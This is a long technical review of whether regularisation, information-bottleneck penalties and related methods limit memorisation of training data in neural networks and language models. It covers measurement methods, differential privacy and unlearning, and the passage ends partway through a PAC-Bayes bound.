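# Does regularisation limit the memorisation of training data in learned representations?

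## What memorisation, regularisation and representation mean here

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable parameters, called weights, which training tunes to fit a set of examples. Memorisation means retaining details of particular examples, as opposed to patterns that hold across many of them. A language model that can recite a page of a novel has memorised that page, while one that closes an open bracket in a line of code has probably learned a general rule of code. Regularisation makes a network keep less detail, usually by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises or by injecting noise. Engineers mostly use it to improve performance on new data. It is a separate question whether it also stops networks from retaining private records or dangerous know-how.

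Given an input X, such as a photograph or a sentence, the network computes intermediate values layer by layer. The values at a given layer are the representation Z of that input, and the remaining layers use Z to predict a target Y, such as a label or the next word. Each new input produces a new Z, while the weights W persist. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) starts from the premise that, after training, the weights are all that remains of the training data in the network.

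Three ordinary regularisers come up throughout the literature. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Dropout switches off a random subset of activations at each step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Early stopping ends training once performance on held-out data stops improving. All three target overfitting, which is good performance on the training data at the expense of new data. Slack and Al Moubayed's *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* attributes the effect of weight decay and dropout on memorisation to the prevention of overfitting.

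### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. Mutual information, I(A;B), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For example, learning whether a die roll is even provides 1 bit of information about the roll, out of the roughly 2.6 bits needed to specify it completely.

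The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence from the 90% coin to the fair coin is about 0.53 bits. In the other direction it is about 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, though it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

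One identity ties the last two ideas together. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use it often:

$$I(Z;X) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))\right]$$

The mutual information between an input X and its representation Z is the average distance between the distribution of representations that one input produces and the distribution of representations across all inputs. If every input produces the same distribution, Z carries no information about X. Because this distance is a KL divergence, a KL penalty can limit that information.

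The information bottleneck (IB), which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, builds the limit into the training objective. Training minimises H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X), where H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the target Y that remains once Z is known, and I(Z;X) is the information Z carries about the input X. H(Y|Z) is therefore small when Z predicts Y well. A larger β gives more weight to reducing I(Z;X).

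### What a representation carries and what the weights store

The bottleneck limits I(Z;X), the information that a representation Z carries about the current input X. Memorisation concerns I(W;D), the information that the weights W store about the training set D. One can be very small while the other is very large, but people easily confuse them because both are information the network keeps about data.

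Achille and Soatto revisit a known demonstration in which AlexNet, an image classifier, reaches high accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs after researchers replace the true labels with random ones. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network has to store each label separately. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and a random choice among ten takes about 3.3 bits to record, so perfect recall needs roughly 166,000 bits in the weights. Yet the last layer only has to convey 3.3 bits about each image. A bottleneck that reduced I(Z;X) to 3.3 bits would therefore leave all of this memorisation in place.

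Conversely, a network with random weights that has never been trained has an I(W;D) of exactly zero, yet its representations may preserve each input almost perfectly. Achille and colleagues find that their measure of information in the weights bounds how much information the activations carry about new inputs, but that there is no bound in the other direction.

Both quantities are hard to work with. In an ordinary deterministic network, I(Z;X) is infinite for continuous inputs, which is one reason bottleneck methods add noise. I(W;D) has a similar problem when training is deterministic, and *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) notes that bounds built on it then become infinite or trivial. Even when training is random, I(W;D) is hard to estimate. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) cites a proof that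 estimates from finite data run into statistical limits once the true value reaches hundreds of bits, and the CIFAR-10 example is far above that. Experimenters therefore rarely measure I(W;D) directly and instead look for signs of it in the model's behaviour.

### Three uses of a KL penalty

"KL regularisation" can mean three quite different things, depending on which distributions go into the formula.

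In a variational information bottleneck (VIB), the penalty applies to a noisy representation. For each input, the network computes a mean and a variance instead of a single vector, then samples the representation Z from the bell curve they define. The penalty is the KL divergence from that bell curve to a fixed prior, typically one with mean zero and variance one, so making an input's representation more distinctive increases the penalty. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) uses a version for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Its nonparametric bottleneck (NVIB) gives every position in the text its own bell curve and a weight, and a weight near zero drops the position. Two KL terms limit I(Z;X), the information Z carries about the input. One keeps the vectors noisy, and the other keeps the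 number of active positions small.

A KL penalty can also apply to noisy weights. Achille and colleagues choose a distribution P(w) over weights before seeing any data and a distribution Q(w|D) afterwards, and score the pair by

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[L_D(w)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q(w|D) \,\|\, P(w))$$

where L_D is the loss on the training set. The intuition is about precision. If someone can jiggle a weight without raising the loss, that weight needs few digits and holds little information; if a tiny change ruins performance, it holds a lot. This penalty does bear on what the network stores. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) gives the exact link: with the best possible fixed prior, the KL term averaged over datasets equals I(W;D).

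The last kind compares outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second network that approximates human preferences. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual extra term, a penalty on the KL divergence between the completions of the model in training and those of the starting model. The penalty is meant to stop the model from overfitting to the reward, and it does not refer to Z or to the contents of W. If the starting model recites a page of a novel, the model in training incurs no penalty for continuing to recite it but does incur one for stopping.

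### How researchers measure memorisation

Most measures of memorisation share a structure. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, treats definitions of memorisation and privacy attacks as one family, in which each member compares the probability that a model gives to the sensitive text with a reference. They differ in the reference and the decision rule, so knowing the reference helps in interpreting any reported number.

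Label memorisation applies to classifiers. To measure it, researchers train many networks with a given example and many without it, then compare how often each group predicts the label that example was given. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) credits this leave-one-out idea to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "truck" will score high, because only networks that saw the wrong label reproduce it. The method requires too much computation for large language models. The score can also miss stored content when the training set contains duplicates, since networks trained without the example have still seen a copy of it.

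Membership inference tests only whether a record was in the training data. An attacker computes a score for the record, often based on the probability the model assigns to it, and declares it a training example if the score passes a threshold. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) argues that such attacks are an effective measure of privacy risk because a defence against them also protects against stronger attacks, such as reconstructing the data. However, a successful attack doesn't show what else the model could reveal about the record. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from hundreds of small models and predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for reliable membership inference on the average example. Failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack that fails on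 the average example may still succeed on an unusual one.

Extraction tests measure whether a model reproduces its training text. In the exact version, the tester gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Slack and Al Moubayed use openings of 12 to 20 tokens and require the next 20 to match. Other researchers use openings of 50 tokens and require the next 50 to match, so extraction rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

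A yes-or-no test of this sort misses near misses. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding reproduces the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. At the next position the correct token is only the model's second choice, so the output veers off and the test records a failure. With ordinary random sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens, the same model produces the whole passage with a probability of 16.2% per attempt. Hayes and colleagues therefore score the probability itself. For a passage z with a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of k tokens, it is a product over the suffix:

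$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

The probability p_z of generating a passage in one attempt is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Fifty tokens at 99% each give about 60%, and fifty at 90% each give about half a percent. Generating the passage at least once with probability p takes n attempts, where n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z). If p_z is 16.2%, seventeen attempts give a 95% chance.

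Extraction can still mislead in both directions. Morris and colleagues argue that producing a string does not prove memorisation, since a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, think this goes too far. They prompted OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and, as a control, 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. The model reproduced 10-token continuations for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the control passages, which it could not have memorised. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and close to zero. I think the two groups disagree less than it seems, because both want a baseline for predictable text.

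The same experiments show that extraction misses most of the memorised text. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B gives 68.5% of the book a higher probability than it gives any text in a matched book by the same author that it had not trained on. Only 12.3% of the book would be generated verbatim within 100,000 attempts, with 95% probability. The rest of the memorised text can be detected from the model's probabilities but not from ordinary outputs. An intervention that reduces extraction may therefore leave text memorised but harder to extract.

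Counterfactual memorisation accounts for predictability more directly. Pappu and colleagues count an example as memorised if a model trained on it completes it and a model trained without it does not, allowing small differences in the text. Closing the bracket after `range(10` does not count, because both models would do it. Strictly, the definition requires a new control model for every example, but they used one fixed control trained on none of the test examples. Duplicates cause the same problem here as they do with labels.

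Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits. A model that assigns high probability to a text can also compress it well, so they compare its code length with that of a reference model. If the reference model uses 200 bits to encode a passage and the model under study uses 50, they count the 150-bit difference as unintended memorisation. They also use this measure to estimate a model's total storage capacity. However, its accuracy depends on the reference model. For real text they used a larger model trained on a superset of the same data, and where that model has also memorised a passage, the difference shrinks towards zero.

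### Sensitive content and hazardous content

Extraction and counterfactual tests work better for some concerns than others, and they suit sensitive content well. Such content is often a single record, such as a phone number, a medical note or a password. Little in the rest of the data predicts that record, so a model that produces it has almost certainly stored it.

Hazardous knowledge is usually a pattern that a model learns across many documents, rather than a discrete piece of training data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, and give "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" as an example of such a pattern. No single document holds the knowledge, so deleting one paper need not remove it. How much a model should forget is a matter of policy. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model meant to forget bomb-making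 should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the broadly relevant chemistry as well. A model could also fail every test of verbatim recall and still explain a hazardous procedure in its own words, so researchers test for hazardous knowledge with exam questions. The best-known set, WMDP, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A lower score on it measures a loss of capability, but does not show which training documents the weights still reflect.

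A regulariser that discourages one-off details could therefore limit memorisation of the phone number without affecting the chemistry, because regularisation tends to preserve knowledge that recurs across documents.

### Guarantees, suppression and removal

Every test above can fail to find something that is there. Differential privacy (DP) offers a proof instead, and it is the yardstick for anyone who claims that training limits memorisation. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible trained models,

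$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Ignoring δ, differential privacy (DP) with ε = 1 means that including someone's record can make no outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, which is a weak formal guarantee. The bound holds for every record, however unusual. Low mutual information between the weights and the training data, I(W;D), does not protect every record in this way, because it is an average over datasets. A sixteen-digit card number takes at most about 53 bits, so a network could store very little about its training set overall and still contain the full number. However, the DP guarantee weakens as the same content appears in more records, and it does not stop a model from learning patterns that emerge across many documents.

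DP is applied during training, whereas machine unlearning tries to make an already trained model forget data. The unlearning literature distinguishes removal from suppression. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for strict removal, which requires the altered model to be statistically close to one retrained from scratch without the data in question. They adapt the DP inequality as one way to define "close". Suppression only requires that the model stop producing the content. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, explains that many methods only suppress content because true removal often means changing all the parameters, which scales badly and can damage the model.

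A method can remove training data from a model without suppressing similar outputs, or suppress outputs without removing the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman may still draw something that resembles him. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by locating internal features specific to the "forgotten" class and amplifying them while the network ran. For most methods, the classifier recognised the class again, so the information was still in the intermediate layers.

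The distinction matters especially for bottlenecks. El Zein and colleagues insert a bottleneck between a language model and its output layer, freeze everything else, and show that p_z falls for passages from copyrighted books. Because the original weights are unchanged, anyone with the model file can remove the added layer and extract the passages as easily as before.

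## Theory: how a KL penalty limits what a representation keeps of its input

A bottleneck in a language model acts on Z, the representation of the text the model is currently processing. The theory behind it comes from *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), which defines the relevant part of a signal X. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps all the words, but it doesn't show who was speaking, and whether that matters depends on the purpose. Older theories of lossy compression required engineers to decide in advance how bad each kind of distortion was. Tishby and colleagues replaced that decision with a second variable Y, such as the words or the speaker's name, and counted information in X as relevant if it helps to predict Y.

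They look for the way of turning inputs into representations, p(z|x), that minimises

$$I(Z;X) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

At β = 0 the best solution maps every input to the same point, and as β grows the representation becomes arbitrarily detailed. The optimal solution has the form

$$p(z|x) \propto p(z)\,\exp\left[-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|z))\right]$$

An input x is likely to receive the code z if x and z lead to similar predictions about Y. Two photographs that imply the same label probabilities therefore get the same codes, however different they look.

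The form introduced earlier, H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X), has β on the other term, so increasing β has the opposite effect. The two forms express the same trade-off because I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and H(Y) does not depend on the representation. Everything below uses this second convention.

### A loss that a network can minimise

The exact solution requires the full joint distribution of X and Y, which is unknown for photographs or text. Computing I(Z;X) requires p(z), the distribution of representations across all possible inputs, and computing I(Z;Y) requires p(y|z), the true probability of each target given a representation. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced each of these distributions with a computable approximation in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*.

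In place of p(y|z) they use a decoder q(y|z), a second network that predicts the target from Z. No decoder can predict better on average than the true probabilities, so

$$I(Z;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y|z)\right] + H(Y)$$

In place of p(z) they use a prior r(z), a fixed distribution that they choose in advance. To see what this does to I(Z;X), split the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

$$\log\frac{p(z|x)}{r(z)} = \log\frac{p(z|x)}{p(z)} + \log\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}$$

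Averaging over inputs and their representations gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z))\right] = I(Z;X) + \mathrm{KL}(p(z)\,\|\,r(z))$$

The average penalty equals the mutual information I(Z;X) plus KL(p(z)‖r(z)), the mismatch between the actual distribution of representations and the prior. KL divergence is never negative, so the average penalty is an upper bound on I(Z;X). It is smallest when r(z) equals the true p(z), and it then equals I(Z;X). Tishby and colleagues cite this result as a lemma and credit it to Csiszár and Tusnády.

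With both substitutions, the loss over N training examples is

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z|x_n)}\left[-\log q(y_n|z)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(z|x_n)\,\|\,r(z))\Big)$$

This loss is an ordinary prediction loss plus β times the average KL divergence. To train through the random sampling step, Alemi and colleagues write each sample as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard random noise that doesn't depend on the weights. Gradients can then flow back into the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the variational autoencoder, a generative model, is a special case in which the target is the input and β is 1.

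### The Gaussian case

Suppose each input produces a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² in every dimension, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. One dimension then costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)\ \text{nats}$$

With mean 1 and variance 0.25, the KL divergence is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.82 nats (1.18 bits). The mean's distance from zero contributes 0.5 nats and the low variance about 0.32. The divergence adds up across dimensions, so 64 such dimensions give a total of about 75 bits.

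Small variations on this example show how large the gap between the penalty and I(Z;X) can be. If every input has the same bell curve with mean 1 and variance 0.25, the penalty is still 1.18 bits per dimension, but Z carries no information about X. If half the inputs have mean 1 and half have mean −1, the penalty is the same, but Z carries at most 1 bit about X because there are only two cases to tell apart. The bound is exact if the means themselves follow a bell curve around zero with variance 0.75. The representations then match the prior overall, and both the penalty and I(Z;X) are 1 bit. A noisy representation with a low penalty therefore carries little information about its input, but one with a high penalty may carry a lot or none.

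Raising β gives the KL penalty more weight relative to the prediction loss, so training moves the means towards zero and the variances towards one. When the two groups have means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 0.25, a decoder that uses only the sign of z misclassifies about 2% of inputs. If the means move to 0.5 and −0.5 and the variance rises to 0.75, the KL divergence falls from 1.18 to 0.21 bits, but the decoder misclassifies 28%. Distinctions that contribute little to predicting Y tend to disappear first, since losing them raises the prediction loss least.

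When the encoder maps every input to a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the penalty is zero and Z is pure noise. For β of 1 or more, this collapse is optimal. Z depends on Y only through X, so I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(Z;X), and each bit Z keeps about X raises the penalty by at least as much as it can lower the prediction loss.

Collapse can come much earlier in practice. Alemi and colleagues trained a network with a 256-dimensional bottleneck on handwritten digits from MNIST. The error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where I(Z;X) fell below the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. At very small β, the variances shrank towards zero, and the nearly deterministic network overfitted. At an intermediate β of 0.001, it misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for the plain network and 1.34% with dropout.

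The best results came with a penalty of roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. That is a loose limit for privacy, since 16 bits are enough to single out one of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Stronger compression can hide individual images, though. Alemi and colleagues found that a two-dimensional version with β = 0.1 still classified well, while the bell curves for images of the same digit overlapped heavily. An observer would have had difficulty telling which image had produced a given Z. The two-dimensional network was less accurate overall, so this does not show that a larger network could blur images as much without losing accuracy.

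### Why the irrelevant detail goes first

Achille and Soatto make the intuition about irrelevant detail precise for an ideal representation. They call Z sufficient if it keeps all the information that the input has about the target, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(Z;X). A nuisance N is anything that affects the input but is independent of the target, such as the lighting in a photograph of a digit. If Z is sufficient and depends on N only through X, then

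$$I(Z;N) \le I(Z;X) - I(X;Y)$$

Z cannot carry more information about the target and the nuisance together than it carries about X. A sufficient Z carries I(X;Y) bits about the target, and because the nuisance is independent of the target, any information about the nuisance is additional. In a balanced ten-class problem where the image determines the label, I(X;Y) is 3.3 bits, so a sufficient Z that carries 75 bits about the image can use up to about 72 of them to describe nuisances, while one that carries 5 bits can use at most 1.7.

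Achille and Soatto also show that there is always some nuisance for which the two sides are equal, up to a residual of at most H(Y|X), which is zero if the input determines the target. Under these conditions, a sufficient representation ignores as much irrelevant detail as possible exactly when it is minimal. The bottleneck objective reaches this ideal only as β goes to zero. At larger values, it also loses some information about the target.

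Depth can have a similar effect. Achille and Soatto prove that in a chain of layers, the last layer is the least sensitive to nuisances if it is still sufficient. Noise or a narrow layer along the way therefore helps, if the network still trains well. Skip connections, which carry values past a layer, break the chain between individual layers, but whole blocks of layers still form a chain.

Minimality removes nuisances, the details of the input that the training task does not use. Memorised content is not a nuisance in this sense, because the task uses it. When a language model trains to predict the next token, the digits of a phone number in its training text are the target, so a sufficient representation has to keep whatever identifies the surrounding passage. Random labels pose the same problem because they are also the target.

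There are still two reasons to expect some effect on recitation. El Zein and colleagues start from the intuition that reciting a passage relies on finer detail in the hidden representations than ordinary prediction does, so a penalty strong enough to reduce sufficiency should affect recitation more than prediction. They also train their bottleneck on reasoning examples, not on the novels they later test, so the detail that identifies a page of a novel is closer to a nuisance for the added layer. Both arguments are plausible, but neither follows from the theorem.

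### NVIB: limiting vectors and positions

A transformer has no single vector Z to put noise on. It keeps one vector per token, and later layers read these vectors through attention, which computes a weighted average according to how well each vector matches a query. Noise on every vector limits what each one carries, but a text of 1,000 tokens still has a hundred times as many vectors as a text of ten. Henderson and Fehr (2022), in *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, designed NVIB to limit the number of vectors as well. They tested it between an encoder, which reads a text, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct it. It works as follows:

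1. The encoder computes three things for each position i: a mean vector μ_i, a variance for each dimension, and a pseudo-count α_i, which determines how much weight the position gets. Negative pseudo-counts become zero, and a position with a pseudo-count of zero drops out.
2. The layer adds one further component with mean 0, variance 1 and a pseudo-count of 1. It stands for whatever the text leaves unknown.
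3. During training, the layer samples a vector z_i from each bell curve. It also samples weights π_i, which sum to one, from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares).
4. The decoder reads the result through denoising attention, which treats its query as a noisy copy of one of the vectors and returns the best guess at the original.
5. Training minimises the reconstruction loss plus two KL terms, one for the weights and one for the vectors.

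The pseudo-counts control both the size of the shares and how random they are. If a single position shares the weight with the extra component, a pseudo-count of 9 gives the position 90% of the weight on average, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Lowering the pseudo-count to 1 reduces the average to 50% and raises the standard deviation to 29 points, so the position's contribution becomes smaller and less reliable.

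In denoising attention, the weight on vector z_i for a query u is proportional to

$$\pi_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|u - z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where d is the number of dimensions. Henderson and Fehr show that standard attention is a special case, in which the length of each vector determines its prior weight. NVIB instead makes these weights explicit, so that it can penalise them.

The full loss is L_R + λ_D L_D + λ_G L_G, where L_R is the reconstruction loss and the two λs set the strength of the penalties. In the approximate form that Henderson and Fehr derive, the Gaussian term is

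$$L_G = \frac{\kappa_0}{2}\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_0}\sum_{h=1}^{d}\left(\mu_{ih}^2 + \sigma_{ih}^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_{ih}^2\right)$$

Here α_0 is the sum of all pseudo-counts and κ_0 is the number of vectors the layer samples. This is the KL penalty per dimension from the Gaussian case, weighted by each position's expected share, so detail in a position with a small share adds little to the penalty.

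The Dirichlet term, L_D, compares the distribution of the weights with a prior. With the basic prior, it reaches zero only if every position has a pseudo-count of zero, which would leave the decoder with no information about the input. Henderson and Fehr therefore raise the prior's total pseudo-count by a small amount per token, which they found in preliminary experiments helps to avoid collapse. They also divide both penalties by the length of the text because this made training converge better. The penalties therefore limit the average amount of information per token, so a longer text can carry more in total.

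### Where the bound stops applying

The KL penalty is an average over inputs, so it does not cap the KL divergence of any single input. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with an average divergence of 10 bits, one input could have a divergence of 10,000 bits and the other 999 a divergence of zero. Unusual inputs are the most likely to have a large divergence, because extra detail lowers the prediction loss most where no general pattern predicts the target. These inputs also matter most for privacy. The average in the loss is taken over the training inputs, so it is only an estimate for new inputs.

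The bound also depends on noise. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains why I(Z;X) is useless as a measure without noise. In a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, almost any choice of weights gives different inputs different representations, if only slightly. The mutual information is therefore infinite for continuous inputs, as noted earlier, and constant for a finite set. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits in every hidden layer throughout training. This is true even of a narrow layer, because a single real number can hold arbitrarily fine detail.

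Small amounts of noise barely affect accuracy. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the hidden layers of a convolutional image classifier and trained it on MNIST. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the network made about 51 errors on the validation images, compared with 50 without noise. At 0.2 it made 86, and at 0.5 about 2,200. Unlike in VIB, the amount of noise was fixed and the same everywhere, so training could not concentrate it where it did the least harm.

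Many bottleneck systems switch the noise off at test time. Henderson and Fehr give the decoder the mean distribution instead of a sample, and El Zein and colleagues do much the same in their language models. Z is then a deterministic function of the input, and the bound on I(Z;X) no longer applies. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes two inputs with means of 0.50 and 0.51 almost indistinguishable, but without noise they can always be told apart.

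Training with noise can still have a lasting effect. The decoder has learned to ignore small differences, and positions with a pseudo-count of zero remain absent. The encoder in *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2023) masks its final vectors at a threshold of 0.1, in both training and testing. Denoising attention also uses the variances at test time, and for a very uncertain position it returns something close to the query itself, which gives the decoder little new information. The outputs may well reveal less, but only experiments can show how much. Someone with access to the activations could also train a new decoder that uses the small differences.

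Leaving the noise on does not fully solve the problem if an observer can sample the same representation repeatedly. In the earlier example of a dimension whose means have variance 0.75 and whose noise has variance 0.25, one sample carries 1 bit about the input. The average of twelve samples carries 2.6 bits, because averaging reduces the noise variance to a twelfth. A guarantee for a deployed system would also require a limit on the number of samples.

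### Do networks compress without a penalty?

The penalty would be largely redundant if ordinary training compressed representations anyway. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that it does. They trained small networks on 4,096 possible inputs with no explicit regularisation, and estimated mutual information by sorting each neuron's activation into 30 bins. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the labels. In a second phase, which took up most of the training, the layers lost information about the input. They attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, and believed that the loss largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.

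Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original tanh activation function, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. When they switched to the more common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the estimated information about the input only rose. They traced the difference to the bins, which are part of the measurement and not the network. As the weights of a tanh network grow, nearly all activations land in the two outermost bins, so the estimate for a single neuron falls towards 1 bit. They also found comparable compression when they trained on all the data at once, which rules out random batches as the main cause.

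Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem with bins by building noise into the network itself, which makes I(Z;X) finite. Some of their networks compressed because representations of inputs from the same class clustered together during training, until the noise made them indistinguishable. Clustering can also occur with other activation functions, and they constructed a small network that compresses using a relative of ReLU, contrary to what Saxe and colleagues had claimed. In the original architecture with plain ReLU, however, they saw almost no compression.

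Both groups of critics doubt that compression causes good performance on new data. In the tanh network of Goldfeld and colleagues, the test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes through the data, while two of the layers were still compressing. When they constrained the weights so that the neurons did not saturate, compression disappeared and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. Their experiments weaken the original claim that compression causes good generalisation, but provide less evidence about what does. A later review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), argues that bottleneck theory generally does not fit the deterministic networks that people mostly use.

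Goldfeld and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on MNIST with dropout, an ordinary form of regularisation, and sorted each activation into just two bins. The 10,000 images they tested still had almost 10,000 different codes in every layer and throughout training. Images of the same digit did move closer together in the later layers, so the network had learned to group them without discarding the details that distinguished them.

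A network can also lose irrelevant detail without compressing its input overall. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on inputs in which some dimensions were irrelevant to the task. The networks' information about those dimensions fell during training while their total information about the input rose. This fall happened as the networks learned the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. Ordinary training therefore does some of the filtering that Achille and Soatto describe, but it does not keep I(Z;X) low.

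These experiments used small networks, and their methods do not extend easily to language models. Goldfeld and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for a good estimate of the entropy used to compute I(Z;X) grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a language model's hidden vectors have thousands. El Zein and colleagues, who work with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, impose compression with the two NVIB penalties rather than relying on it to arise by itself.

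## Theory: information in the weights, and proofs that some memorisation is necessary

A bottleneck on Z, the representation of the current input, does not prevent the weights from memorising, as the results with random CIFAR-10 labels showed. The early layers of a network can act as a lookup table that assigns each training image one of ten codes. Z then has to carry only 3.3 bits per image, while the weights store the 166,000 bits for all the training labels.

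A stronger penalty on Z doesn't solve this, because no value of β makes it optimal to fit real labels but not random ones. Within the training set, both kinds of label are a fixed function of the image, and both take 3.3 bits to encode. If the encoder is flexible enough to learn either function, the optimal solution keeps all 3.3 bits when β is below 1 and none when β is 1 or more. Random labels may still be harder for a real VIB network to fit, because a lookup table takes longer to learn than a visual pattern, but the limit on I(Z;X) doesn't cause this.

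A limit on Z does restrict some of the weights in one case, when engineers freeze the layers below Z. The layers above Z then receive the training inputs only through Z. With one noisy sample of Z per example, N examples can put at most N × I(Z;X) bits about the inputs into those upper layers. For 50,000 images at 3.3 bits each, the limit is again 166,000 bits, and each further pass over the data with fresh noise raises it.

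### Penalising information in the weights

Achille and Soatto put the penalty on the weights instead. They split the training loss into four parts, where x and y are the training inputs and labels, w the weights, and θ the unknown parameters of the process that generated the data:

$$\underbrace{H(y|x,\theta)}_{\text{unavoidable error}} + \underbrace{I(\theta;y|x,w)}_{\text{patterns missed}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{poor fit of the model}} - \underbrace{I(y;w|x,\theta)}_{\text{memorisation}}$$

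The memorisation term is the information that the weights hold about the training labels beyond what θ could explain. It enters the loss with a minus sign, so a network can lower its training loss by memorising labels as well as by learning the pattern. Adding the term back to the loss would cancel this incentive, but computing it is at least as hard as fitting the model. Achille and Soatto therefore add β I(W;D), which is never smaller than the memorisation term when β is 1. Since I(W;D) is also too hard to compute, they replace it with KL(Q‖P), the penalty on noisy weights introduced earlier.

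This works because learning the pattern takes at most H(θ) of information, the entropy of the parameters, however many examples there are, while memorising labels adds about the same amount with each example. Suppose a visual rule takes 10,000 nats to store and reduces the loss by 2 nats on each of 50,000 images. Storing it is worthwhile for any β up to 10. A random ten-class label takes 2.3 nats to store and reduces the loss by 2.3 nats once, so storing it is worthwhile only when β is below 1.

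The same arithmetic suggests that the penalty is weak against repeated content. A record that appears 100 times takes no more space to store than one that appears once, but storing it reduces the loss 100 times as much. The penalty would outweigh that reduction only if β exceeded 100, and the visual rule would disappear at a much lower β.

PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that gives guarantees for randomised predictors, leads to almost the same loss. Achille and colleagues use a version in which, with probability at least 1 − η over the choice of training set,

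$$L_{\text{test}} \le \frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\beta}}\left[L_{\text{train}} + \frac{\beta}{N}\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log\frac{1}{\eta}\right)\right]$$

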